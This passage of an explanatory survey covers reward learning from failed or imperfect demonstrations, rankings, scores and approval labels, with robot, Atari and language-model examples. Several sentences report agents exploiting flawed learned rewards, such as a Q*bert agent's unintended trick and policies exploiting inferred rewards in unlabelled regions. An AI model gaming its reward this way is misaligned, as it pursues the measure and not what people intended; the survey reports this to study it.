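The real-world data came from a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets a remote user move among other people. An expert drove it towards someone while politely avoiding a bystander, in 47 recorded trajectories. For safety, the 59 failures were recorded in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features. Nobody knew the true reward function, so the researchers used the older method to fit one to the successes and another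 to the failures, treated both as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, IRLF again did better on the successful objective, but no better at avoiding the failures, which good behaviour alone had already made rare. The researchers did not run the learned policy on the robot. In all three tests, a person or program produced the failures on purpose, which makes them more consistent than accidents.

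### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

People can perform poorly without failing outright. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from several imperfect people at once. Each person has a declared bound, ε, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all of them stay within their bounds.

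A policy's occupancy d(s,a) is the share of its time, with later moments discounted, that it spends taking action a in state s. Multiplying each share by the reward r(s,a) and adding up gives the policy's average reward, r·d. A demonstrator's shortfall is the gap between this and the best average reward that any policy could achieve:

shortfall(r, d) = (maximum of r·d′ over all policies) − r·d

The rewards are never negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, which gives a bound of 0.1 a definite meaning. To turn the bounds into linear constraints, Kim and colleagues introduce a number v(s) for each state, which is an upper estimate of the return available from there. A reward function survives if some choice of v satisfies

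v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ × (average of v over the next states), for every state and action
(1 − γ) × (average of v over the starting states) − r·dᵏ ≤ εᵏ, for every demonstrator k

Each demonstrator adds a constraint, and the remaining reward functions are those that satisfy all the constraints. Every constraint is linear in r and v, so standard linear programming can search these reward functions.

Suppose the tea robot has only to choose where to put the cup. The table, the desk and the windowsill have rewards a, b and c. Ana puts half her cups on the table and half on the desk, and her bound is 0.1, so

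(largest of a, b and c) − (a + b)/2 ≤ 0.1

Rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this with no shortfall. Now Ben joins, also with a bound of 0.1, and puts half his cups on the table and half on the windowsill. Under the same rewards his shortfall would be 0.25, which exceeds his bound, so those rewards are ruled out.

The surviving set can never grow when someone joins. It shrinks exactly when the newcomer's bound is smaller than the largest shortfall that any surviving reward function gives them. For Ben this is 0.4, which he would lose if the rewards were 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Any bound below 0.4 would therefore have narrowed the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that guarantees narrowing:

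newcomer's bound < (share of their time in state-action pairs nobody has visited) / (number of pairs already visited)

Ben spends half his time on something new and Ana has covered two places, so the test's threshold is 0.25. The test can miss cases, since a bound of 0.3 would fail it but still narrow the set.

Some useless reward functions always remain in the set, including the one that gives everything the same reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a weak baseline, such as acting at random. With Ana and Ben, this gives a reward of about 0.47 for the table and 0.27 for each of the other places. The robot will therefore always use the table, although neither person used it more than half the time.

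This works only if the bounds are true. If the table is really worth 0.8 and the other places 0.1 each, Ana and Ben each lose 0.35, so a declared bound of 0.1 rules out the true values. With bounds of 0.35, the same procedure returns exactly 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the bounds do not exclude any of the correct reward functions. They measure error by the largest shortfall that any surviving reward function gives to the truly optimal policy, whose occupancy is d\*. One guarantee covers demonstrators who are close to optimal, individually or as a blend:

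error ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

where d is any weighted mixture of the demonstrators' occupancies, ε is the same mixture of their bounds, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the differences between the two occupancies.

The other guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator. Take any wrong reward function r, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose there are a correct reward function r′ and a demonstrator k for whom two things hold. The optimal policy's lead over k is larger under r than under r′, and k's bound exceeds their shortfall under r′ by at most δ. Then

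shortfall(r, dᵏ) = shortfall(r, d\*) + r·(d\* − dᵏ)
> δ + r′·(d\* − dᵏ)
= δ + shortfall(r′, dᵏ)
≥ εᵏ

So r violates demonstrator k's bound and is ruled out. If the demonstrators rule out every wrong reward function in this way, the error is at most δ, and Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. This works even if all the demonstrators are bad, provided someone knows quite precisely how bad they are.

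The grid-world experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the agent from one square to another. The optimal policy knows the right action at every portal entrance. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single portal that nobody else did. The comparison method was a maximum-entropy algorithm that pools everyone's behaviour. This table gives the average shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps:

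| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different portal each | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator had a different portal, none of them was close to optimal, and the pooled method hardly improved. This method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including mistakes that most of them share. Ranking the demonstrators would not have helped either, because they were about equally good, but at different things.

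Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Every demonstrator used one of the five tools correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The trained model scored a fully correct solution above one with at most one wrong call 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get. The researchers tested only the ranking of solutions and did not use the learned reward to train a model to solve problems.

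The bounds are often unknown in practice, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. A bound also uses only part of what people know about poor performance, because it only limits how bad a demonstrator can be. A very poor demonstrator therefore gets a loose bound and contributes almost nothing. Requiring a demonstrator to be *at least* a certain amount worse than optimal would not give a convex set, so linear programming could not handle it. A comparison between two demonstrators is easier to add. For example, "Ana does better than Ben by at least g" becomes the linear constraint r·(d for Ana − d for Ben) ≥ g. Kim and colleagues recommend using such comparisons when available.

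### Labelling the steps of a failed attempt

Unlike these two methods, time-weighted contrastive reward learning (*TW-CRL*; Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses time to estimate when a failed attempt went wrong. It is based on the idea of trap states, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot is in a trap state if it pushes an object off a table and cannot reach below the table to retrieve it, though its sensor readings may not show anything unusual at that moment.

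Later states in a failed attempt are more likely to be traps, and later states in a successful one are more likely to be at the goal. Li and colleagues therefore give step t of an attempt lasting T steps the weight

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1))ᵗ

where α controls how strongly the weight concentrates at the end. For ten steps and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5, 0.97 at step 8 and 1 at the end. Each state in a successful attempt gets the label +w(t), and each state in a failed one gets −w(t). A neural network then learns to predict the labels by minimising the squared error. If the robot fills the cup in the same way at step 2 of every attempt, and half the attempts fail, the labels for that state average out to zero. The states that occur only in failures keep their negative labels.

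Training starts by fitting a reward function to successful demonstrations. The agent learns a policy from this reward function, practises, adds its own successes and failures to the data and fits the reward again. Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks, running each five times. Given 35 demonstrations in a maze with traps, it achieved an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the next best method, which also uses failures. In a harder maze, the figures were 201 and 114. But maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did equally well when a simulated arm only had to reach a point.

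Removing either the successes or the failures slowed learning in both trap mazes and slightly lowered the final return. Replacing the time weights with a constant +1 or −1 also worsened the results, especially in the harder maze. The agent found shortcuts that nobody had demonstrated, because the reward function did not simply favour states from the demonstrations.

The method assumes that every failed attempt ends in a bad state. If the tea robot runs out of time one step from the table, the method labels its last state −1, even though that is a very good state to be in. Successful attempts that pass through the same state would offset some of this error, but only if there are enough of them.

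### When poor examples mislead

A failure label covers the whole attempt, including the parts that went well. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues had people control a virtual robot's gripper. They recorded 87 successful grasps and 33 failures with a box-shaped object, and 76 successes and 44 failures with a mug. The failures mostly looked like successes until the last few steps, when the fingers closed slightly off a stable grip. An algorithm that avoided everything in these failures would also avoid reaching for the mug.

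Xie and colleagues' algorithm favours reward functions whose policies resemble the successes more than the failures. Early in training, this comparison is unreliable and can give the opposite of the correct result. They therefore added a term that cancels the comparison whenever the policy resembles the failures more, leaving an ordinary method that uses only successes. This protects the robot from the worst effects of learning from its failures, but it also means the algorithm sometimes ignores them.

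Attempts can also fail for opposite reasons. Suppose a good cup holds 200 millilitres of tea, and half the failed attempts pour 100 while the other half pour 300. The failures then average 200, as the successes do. If volume is a single feature in IRLF and the current policy pours 210, the extra weight is positive, which pushes the robot to pour even more. The successes push it back towards 200, but the failures have made things worse. Separate features for "too little" and "too much" solve the problem, because good cups score zero on both and each failed cup scores above zero on one.

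A method can learn from failures in opposite directions by using their spread instead of their average. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) considers what a robot can learn when people never succeed. Its approach avoids repeating the failed attempts and uses the variation between them to decide what to try next. IEEE Spectrum's *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* describes an earlier version, in which a person failed to prop up a block and to toss a ball into a basket, and the robot used the failures to judge how far to vary its own attempts. If some throws fall short and others go too far, the right throw probably lies between them. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard found that a robot learned a table-tennis task faster from failed human demonstrations than from a random strategy,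 though it still needed a way to detect success.

The source of the failures also matters. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that many tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to do well, and that non-experts could demonstrate failures in a safe simulator. But it is hard to fail on purpose in the way a robot fails by accident. Someone asked to deliver tea badly will probably tip the cup over, which teaches the robot little about the slight wobble that causes most of its spills.

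One solution is to let the robot make the mistakes. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) ran a partly trained robot arm until it missed a grasp, dropped an object or put it in the wrong place, then had an operator take over and complete the task. In 50 trials on each of two tasks, training on these corrections gave better results than training on the same amount of extra data from ordinary starts. The arm learned to copy the corrections and did not infer a reward function, but the same recordings would give a reward learner examples of mistakes that actually happen and of how to recover from them.

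Adding failures helps only if the algorithm can distinguish them from successes. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) reports that adding failed attempts to the training data of a standard imitation method did not improve its performance enough on a lifting task. A modified version that learned different attention patterns for successes and failures did benefit from the added data.

### How bad is a bad mark?

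The attempt in which the robot trod on the dog showed only that the penalty for doing so is more than half a point. As long as the robot can see the dog and walk round it, it makes no difference whether the penalty is one point or a thousand. The size matters when the robot has to take chances, as in the earlier choice between lukewarm tea and hot tea that might scald.

Suppose a robot can take two routes to an upstairs bedroom. The fast route scores 10 with a probability of 99%, but otherwise the robot falls downstairs onto somebody. The slow route always scores 8. If the watchers score the fall as 0, the fast route averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, which is better than the slow route. If they score it as −1000, the fast route averages 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, which is worse. Both scorings rank the outcomes in the same order. The routes tie when the fall scores −190.

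Expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, gives these sizes a meaning. It treats each policy as a lottery over outcomes. If a person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, each outcome has a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The sizes therefore come from the risks that people would accept. Suppose p is the highest probability of disaster at which the household would still accept the fast route. The disaster's utility x then satisfies 10(1 − p) + px = 8, so x = 10 − 2/p. If p is one in ten, x is −10, and if p is one in a thousand, x is −1,990.

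Rating scales make such numbers hard to express. On a scale from 0 to 10, the disaster can score no lower than 0, and the fast route then has the higher average score unless disaster strikes more than one time in five. In principle a bounded scale can hold any utilities, because shifting and stretching them all together changes no decisions. But putting a disaster of −1000 at 0 and a fast delivery at 10 would put a slow delivery at 9.98, and a rater using whole numbers couldn't record the difference between the two deliveries. A success-or-failure label doesn't record how much better success is than failure, so the designers of the espresso robot had to choose the penalty for failure themselves.

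*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models: no algorithm that knows only which answer people prefer to each question can reliably select the model they would prefer overall. In its example, one model gives the better answer to two questions out of three, but the other avoids a critical medical error on the third. Counting wins selects the first model, although people would prefer the second. The researchers asked people how much of a fixed budget they would pay for the better answer to each question. Models trained on these amounts matched people's preferences better than models trained only on which answer was preferred. Earlier work had mostly avoided asking how strongly people prefer an answer, because their responses are noisy and take more effort to give.

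Another way to find the sizes is to watch people make risky choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that a person chooses the policy with the highest average of U(G), where G is the return and U is an increasing function that describes their attitude to risk. If U is a straight line, only the average return matters. If U flattens as returns rise, the person is risk-averse and will give up some average return to avoid a bad result. If U gets steeper, they seek risk.

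In this model, the best action can depend on how much the person has already earned. Someone may gamble on winning €150 or nothing when they have €1,000, but take a certain €50 when they have nothing. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that only the current state matters, so it cannot represent both choices. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step task with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount already earned.

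Demonstrations reveal nothing about U when outcomes are certain, because the path with the highest return is then best whatever U's shape. Even when chance is involved, demonstrations in one environment usually fit many versions of U, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that two of these can lead to entirely different policies in another environment. Demonstrations in several environments narrow the possibilities. If the household takes the slow route when the risk of disaster is one in a hundred, the disaster's utility is at most −190. If it takes the fast route when the risk is one in a thousand, the utility is at least −1,990. To determine U completely, Lazzati and Metelli's theorem requires the person's best policies in every possible environment. Their algorithms also need the reward function as input, and Lazzati and Metelli leave learning it together with U to future work.

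## How is it done when the examples are videos or text?

The methods described so far require someone to decide in advance what to measure. The tea robot can learn a penalty for spills only because its log already includes a count of them. A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers, none of which gives the amount of tea in the saucer. Text has the same problem, since no single word in an answer shows whether the answer is right.

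A neural network can learn its own features from the labels. It passes the image through a series of layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer is still a weighted sum of features, but training also adjusts the weights in the earlier layers, which determine those features. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a network with 64 such features to learn rewards for Atari video games. Its input was four consecutive frames, which show movement as well as position. They blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read the reward off the screen.

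To train the network, an algorithm computes a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs disagree with the labels. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. This repetition is needed because no formula gives the best weights for a network like this.

### A loss for each kind of label

If people mark attempts as successes or failures, the network can act as a classifier. It computes a number z for each attempt and converts it into a probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is

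−log p if the attempt succeeded
−log(1 − p) if it failed

When p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a success and 2.30 for a failure, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The trained classifier's probability can then serve as the reward at the end of a new attempt.

If people score each attempt, the loss is the squared error (v − J(τ))², where v is the score and J(τ) is the sum of the network's rewards along the attempt τ. This is the same regression as before, except that the features are learned.

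If people compare two attempts, A and B, the usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = exp J(B) / (exp J(A) + exp J(B))

The loss is −log of the probability this formula gives the attempt the person chose. Suppose the network's rewards add up to 0.5 for a delivery with a spill and to 2 for a clean one. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the clean delivery a probability of e^1.5/(1 + e^1.5) = 4.48/5.48, or 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose the clean delivery and 1.70 if they chose the one with the spill.

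The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding ten to both leaves it at 82%, so comparisons cannot show whether either attempt was good. The size of the difference reflects how reliably people choose one attempt over the other, which is different from how much better it is. The same formula works for a ranking of several attempts, because the ranking can be split into pairs, with twelve attempts giving 66.

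### Comparing clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning. Three processes ran at the same time. An agent practised the task, trying to maximise the reward that a network predicted. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour and said which was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. The network updated its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far. The researchers assumed that one response in ten was random, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer a given clip could not exceed 95%. Without this cap, predicting an ever larger difference in reward would keep reducing the loss on a pair that everyone judges alike.

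Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, without a hand-written reward function. On eight standard tasks in simulated robotics, 700 human comparisons brought agents close to the results of training on the true reward. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two are hard to judge in that game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for approaching other cars, while the game gives points only for passing them.

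### Learning to do better than the best example

Christiano and colleagues' method needed people to keep answering questions while the agent trained. Brown and colleagues avoided this with T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which learns from a fixed set of ranked attempts that may all be poor. For each Atari game, they saved copies of a game-playing program at different stages of its training, recorded 12 playthroughs, and ranked them by true score. They cut these recordings into 6,000 pairs of snippets, fitted a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained a new agent on the learned reward.

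| Game | Best example | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The T-REX figures are averages over 30 games, for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would look somewhat worse.

An agent can exceed its best example because the reward function is chosen to fit the ranking rather than to give the examples high rewards. Suppose watchers rank three deliveries of tea from worst to best, and these have five, three and two spills respectively. A method that treats the best delivery as nearly optimal will aim for about two spills. A reward of −1 per spill fits the ranking, and under that reward the best possible delivery has no spills, although nobody has demonstrated one.

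This assumes that whatever separates the better examples from the worse ones continues to matter in the same way beyond them. If the three deliveries also took ten, eight and six minutes, a reward of −1 per minute would explain the ranking equally well, and a robot that pursued it would run across the kitchen. Brown and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing learned and true returns on play much better than any example. The two matched well for five of the eight games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly, and in Hero it was useless. The match was also poor in Q\*bert, despite the agent's enormous score. The agent had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the examples, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, so the score is weak evidence that T-REX had learned the aim of the game.

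Cutting the recordings into snippets adds another assumption, because each snippet is given the rank of its whole game. A dull moment from a good game therefore counts as better than a brilliant moment from a bad one. The researchers also chose each pair so that the snippet from the better game started no earlier than the one from the worse game, which encourages rewards that rise as a game goes on. This improved the results and suits games in which players make steady progress.

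The rankings do not have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated wrong answers on about 15% of pairs. For the Atari recordings, people paid online cast six votes on each pair, and the majority was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best example in five of the eight games.

### Making the ranking by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) does without human rankings. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then makes the copy worse on purpose by mixing in more and more random actions, ranks its attempts from least to most noisy, and applies T-REX. Anything that becomes more common as the noise increases, such as tea on the floor, gets a lower reward, while anything equally common at every noise level gets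 a reward close to zero. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise always means worse performance. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, and is wrong by at most ε in any state. The new policy beats the demonstrations on average if

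demonstrator's shortfall > d + 2ε/(1 − γ)

where the shortfall is measured against the best possible policy, and d is the largest difference between the new policy and the best one in the discounted total of any feature. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the demonstrator must fall short by more than 1.5. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when the demonstrator is bad. For a nearly perfect demonstrator, even a small error in the reward can cancel it.

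Rankings help reduce that error by excluding some of the reward functions that good behaviour alone allows. If each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining reward weights, seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap much more than random ones would in the weights they rule out.

### Keeping the scores

A comparison relates an attempt to only one other. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a teacher score whole attempts from 0 to 10 and stored every score, so each new attempt could be compared with all the old ones. 300 scored attempts give 44,850 possible pairs.

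They did not fit the scores by regression, because people cannot score hundreds of attempts precisely. Instead, they converted each pair of scores into a comparison with a degree of certainty. If the scores differ by g, the Bradley-Terry formula should give the better attempt a probability of

1 − 1/(2(g + 2)²)

A gap of five points gives a target of 99%, and a gap of half a point gives 92%. The second figure seems too high, given that people find it hard to keep their scores consistent. Even so, the method handled added noise better than one that treated every comparison as certain, on both tasks tested at the lower noise level and on one of the two at the higher level.

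In four simulated tasks, with a program as the teacher, the method did at least as well as PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels. But in most of the tasks each score covered 300 steps of behaviour, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps, so a person would have had to watch roughly as much footage with either method. In a test with human teachers, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. The teachers could see four earlier attempts beside each new one and revise the old scores.

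### Reward models that work across tasks

Each of these networks learns one task, so a new task needs new labels. Since 2025, robotics researchers have trained reward models that take a written instruction along with the video. Labels from thousands of tasks can then help the model judge a task it has never seen. Most of these systems start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet.

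Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels such videos by assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and a video paired with the wrong instruction gets 0 throughout. To imitate failures, *ReWiND* plays part of a video backwards. A ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might run forward to frame 6 and then back to frame 3, as though the robot had dropped the cup, with labels rising to 0.6 and falling to 0.3. The model was tested on ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct one, which fell to 0.56 without the reversed videos.

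Zhang and colleagues used about 356,000 trajectories from a public collection, plus five demonstrations of each training task on their own robot. They gave a two-armed robot five tasks, some with unfamiliar objects, movements or wording. After an hour of practice, its average success rate rose from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and tell the robot when it had succeeded. The learned reward also did not help policies that confidently performed the wrong task.

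In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). They had found in simulation that robots learned faster from a model's progress scores than from a model's labels of success or failure. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it.

The researchers created examples of failure by pairing the same video with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a perfect attempt at "put the pepper in the pot", a partial success at putting it on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. Language models proposed the new instructions and scores, and a further check removed doubtful ones. The researchers also cut successful videos short. With human-scored attempts from a project called RoboArena, they had 45,072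 training examples.

On 2,831 test examples that people had verified, the larger RoboReward model missed the correct score by 0.67 points on average. The model it started from missed by 0.89, and GPT-5, a much larger general model from 2025, missed by 0.81. Training a smaller RoboReward model without the artificial failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45, but made almost no difference on the RoboArena attempts (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues attribute the similar results to RoboArena's use of a single type of robot. But the rest of the test contains only successes and artificial failures, so part of the improvement may come from the model recognising how the researchers make failures.

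Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used real failures on a larger scale. They collected more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as from people and simulations. Nobody can easily say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, so Robometer does not require it. It learns progress from successful videos, learns to recognise the moment of success, and learns from comparisons that a success is better than a failure at the same task. The total loss is

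progress loss + comparison loss + success loss

The network makes the comparisons with a separate output, rather than by adding up rewards as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The failures therefore improve the progress scores only indirectly, through the layers that all the outputs share.

The indirect effect was large. Liang and colleagues measured how well three versions of the model ordered attempts at the same task in unfamiliar scenes, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

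| Training | Tracking progress in successful videos | Ordering good and bad attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first version would have looked excellent in a test that used only successes. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%.

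These models have also trained real robots, with 20 test trials for each figure in this table:

| Task | Before practice | After practice with each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | RoboReward 50%, human verdicts 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward 80%, human verdicts 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | Robometer 85%, RoboReward 55% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | Robometer 70%, RoboReward 20% |

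The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues, who used the smaller RoboReward model. That model often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. With 20 trials, a difference such as 50% against 75% could be due to chance. Human verdicts gave the best results in the first two tasks even though they recorded only success or failure, so finer scores evidently do not make up for a less accurate judge.

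### Finding the bad moments in a labelled attempt

The espresso robot described earlier, π∗0.6, learns from human verdicts on its own attempts. Amin and colleagues do not train a model to imitate the raters. They train a network to predict the return from any moment onwards, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Comparing predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped:

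advantage = rewards over the next N steps + later prediction − current prediction

Suppose the network now predicts −100, meaning 100 more steps. Ten steps later, after a reward of −1 for each step, it predicts −70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot has dropped the coffee and the new prediction is −150, the advantage is −60. In this way, one label for a whole attempt yields scores for its many parts, provided the network was trained on enough attempts to predict well.

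The policy then learns from all the data, good and bad. Each action is labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, except that actions from human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no human corrections, increased the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and output doubled after the second round. The researchers also used verdicts to remove one fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time from a starting position chosen to provoke the fault.

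### Answers marked good or bad

A language model's answer is also a trajectory. The state is the question plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. A reward model for text takes the question and the complete answer and outputs one number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers to the same question, with the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for clips.

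Pairs can be inconvenient to collect, because somebody has to produce and read two answers to each question. Users of a chatbot more often see one answer and press a button to approve or reject it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the method KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, for labels like these. It needs no separate reward model. For each answer, it computes

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

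and treats r as the answer's reward. Let z be the average of r over answers that the model in training would itself give, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With equal weight on good and bad answers, the loss is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for an answer marked good
1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an answer marked bad

where β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in r. If β(r − z) is 1, the loss is 0.27 for a good answer and 0.73 for a bad one, so training makes good answers more likely than before and bad ones less likely. When r is very far from z in either direction, the curve is almost flat and the label has little effect. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it can also make the model ignore correct labels on difficult answers. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from pairs.

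People can also label parts of an answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgements on individual steps in solutions to mathematical problems. A reward model trained on these judgements picked a correct solution from a large set of candidates for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The labels directly supplied a judgement of each step, which Amin and colleagues' robot had to estimate from whole attempts.

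Judging robot videos is less advanced than judging text. After testing 22 models, Lee and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are far worse at assigning rewards to robots than at working with images and text.

### Learning how behaviour relates to goals

The earlier methods for inferring a reward from behaviour each assume something about how people err, such as Kim and colleagues' declared bounds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with data. It trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using records of how people, or programs standing in for them, behave in many tasks whose rewards are already known.

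One part of the network, f, turns a set of recordings into a list of numbers that summarises the task. Another part, g, takes this summary and a state and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the average of

(g(s, f(recordings)) − true reward of s)²

over tasks and states. The states need not come from the recordings, so the researchers can choose them to cover the places a robot might go. For a new task, the network needs only recordings of behaviour.

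The behaviour does not have to be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the recordings showed the arm only reaching towards the target, as if pointing. On a scale where 1 means the object arrived and 0 means it got no closer, policies trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations scored zero or less. Consistently wrong behaviour, such as reaching for the mirror image of the target, was also informative because the network could learn to reverse the error.

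The method shifts the labelling to an earlier stage, where it needs a lot. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states with known rewards, which a simulator supplied. The requirement varied with the task when the recordings showed an arm circling the wrong place:

| Training data | Reaching a target | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
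| 80 tasks, 10,000 states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |

When the labelled states missed regions that the policy later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of all the reward functions that could explain the behaviour. No method can achieve a higher average reward from the same recordings. The proof assumes that people behave the same way during training and use. A network trained on people who point straight at the table won't necessarily interpret a visitor's nod towards it correctly.

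### What a label costs and what it tells the learner

One way to compare labels is to count the bits of information each one gives. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The figures here are upper limits because they assume that every possible label is equally likely and that people make no mistakes.

| Label | What a person does | Most it can tell | What it leaves out |
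|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Judges one attempt | 1 bit | Where the attempt went wrong |
| Comparison | Judges two clips or answers | 1 bit | Whether either one is good |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Judges one attempt | 2.3 bits | Which moments earned the score |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Judges one attempt | 3.5 bits | Which moments earned the score |
| Ranking of 12 attempts | Sorts all 12 | 29 bits | The sizes of the gaps |

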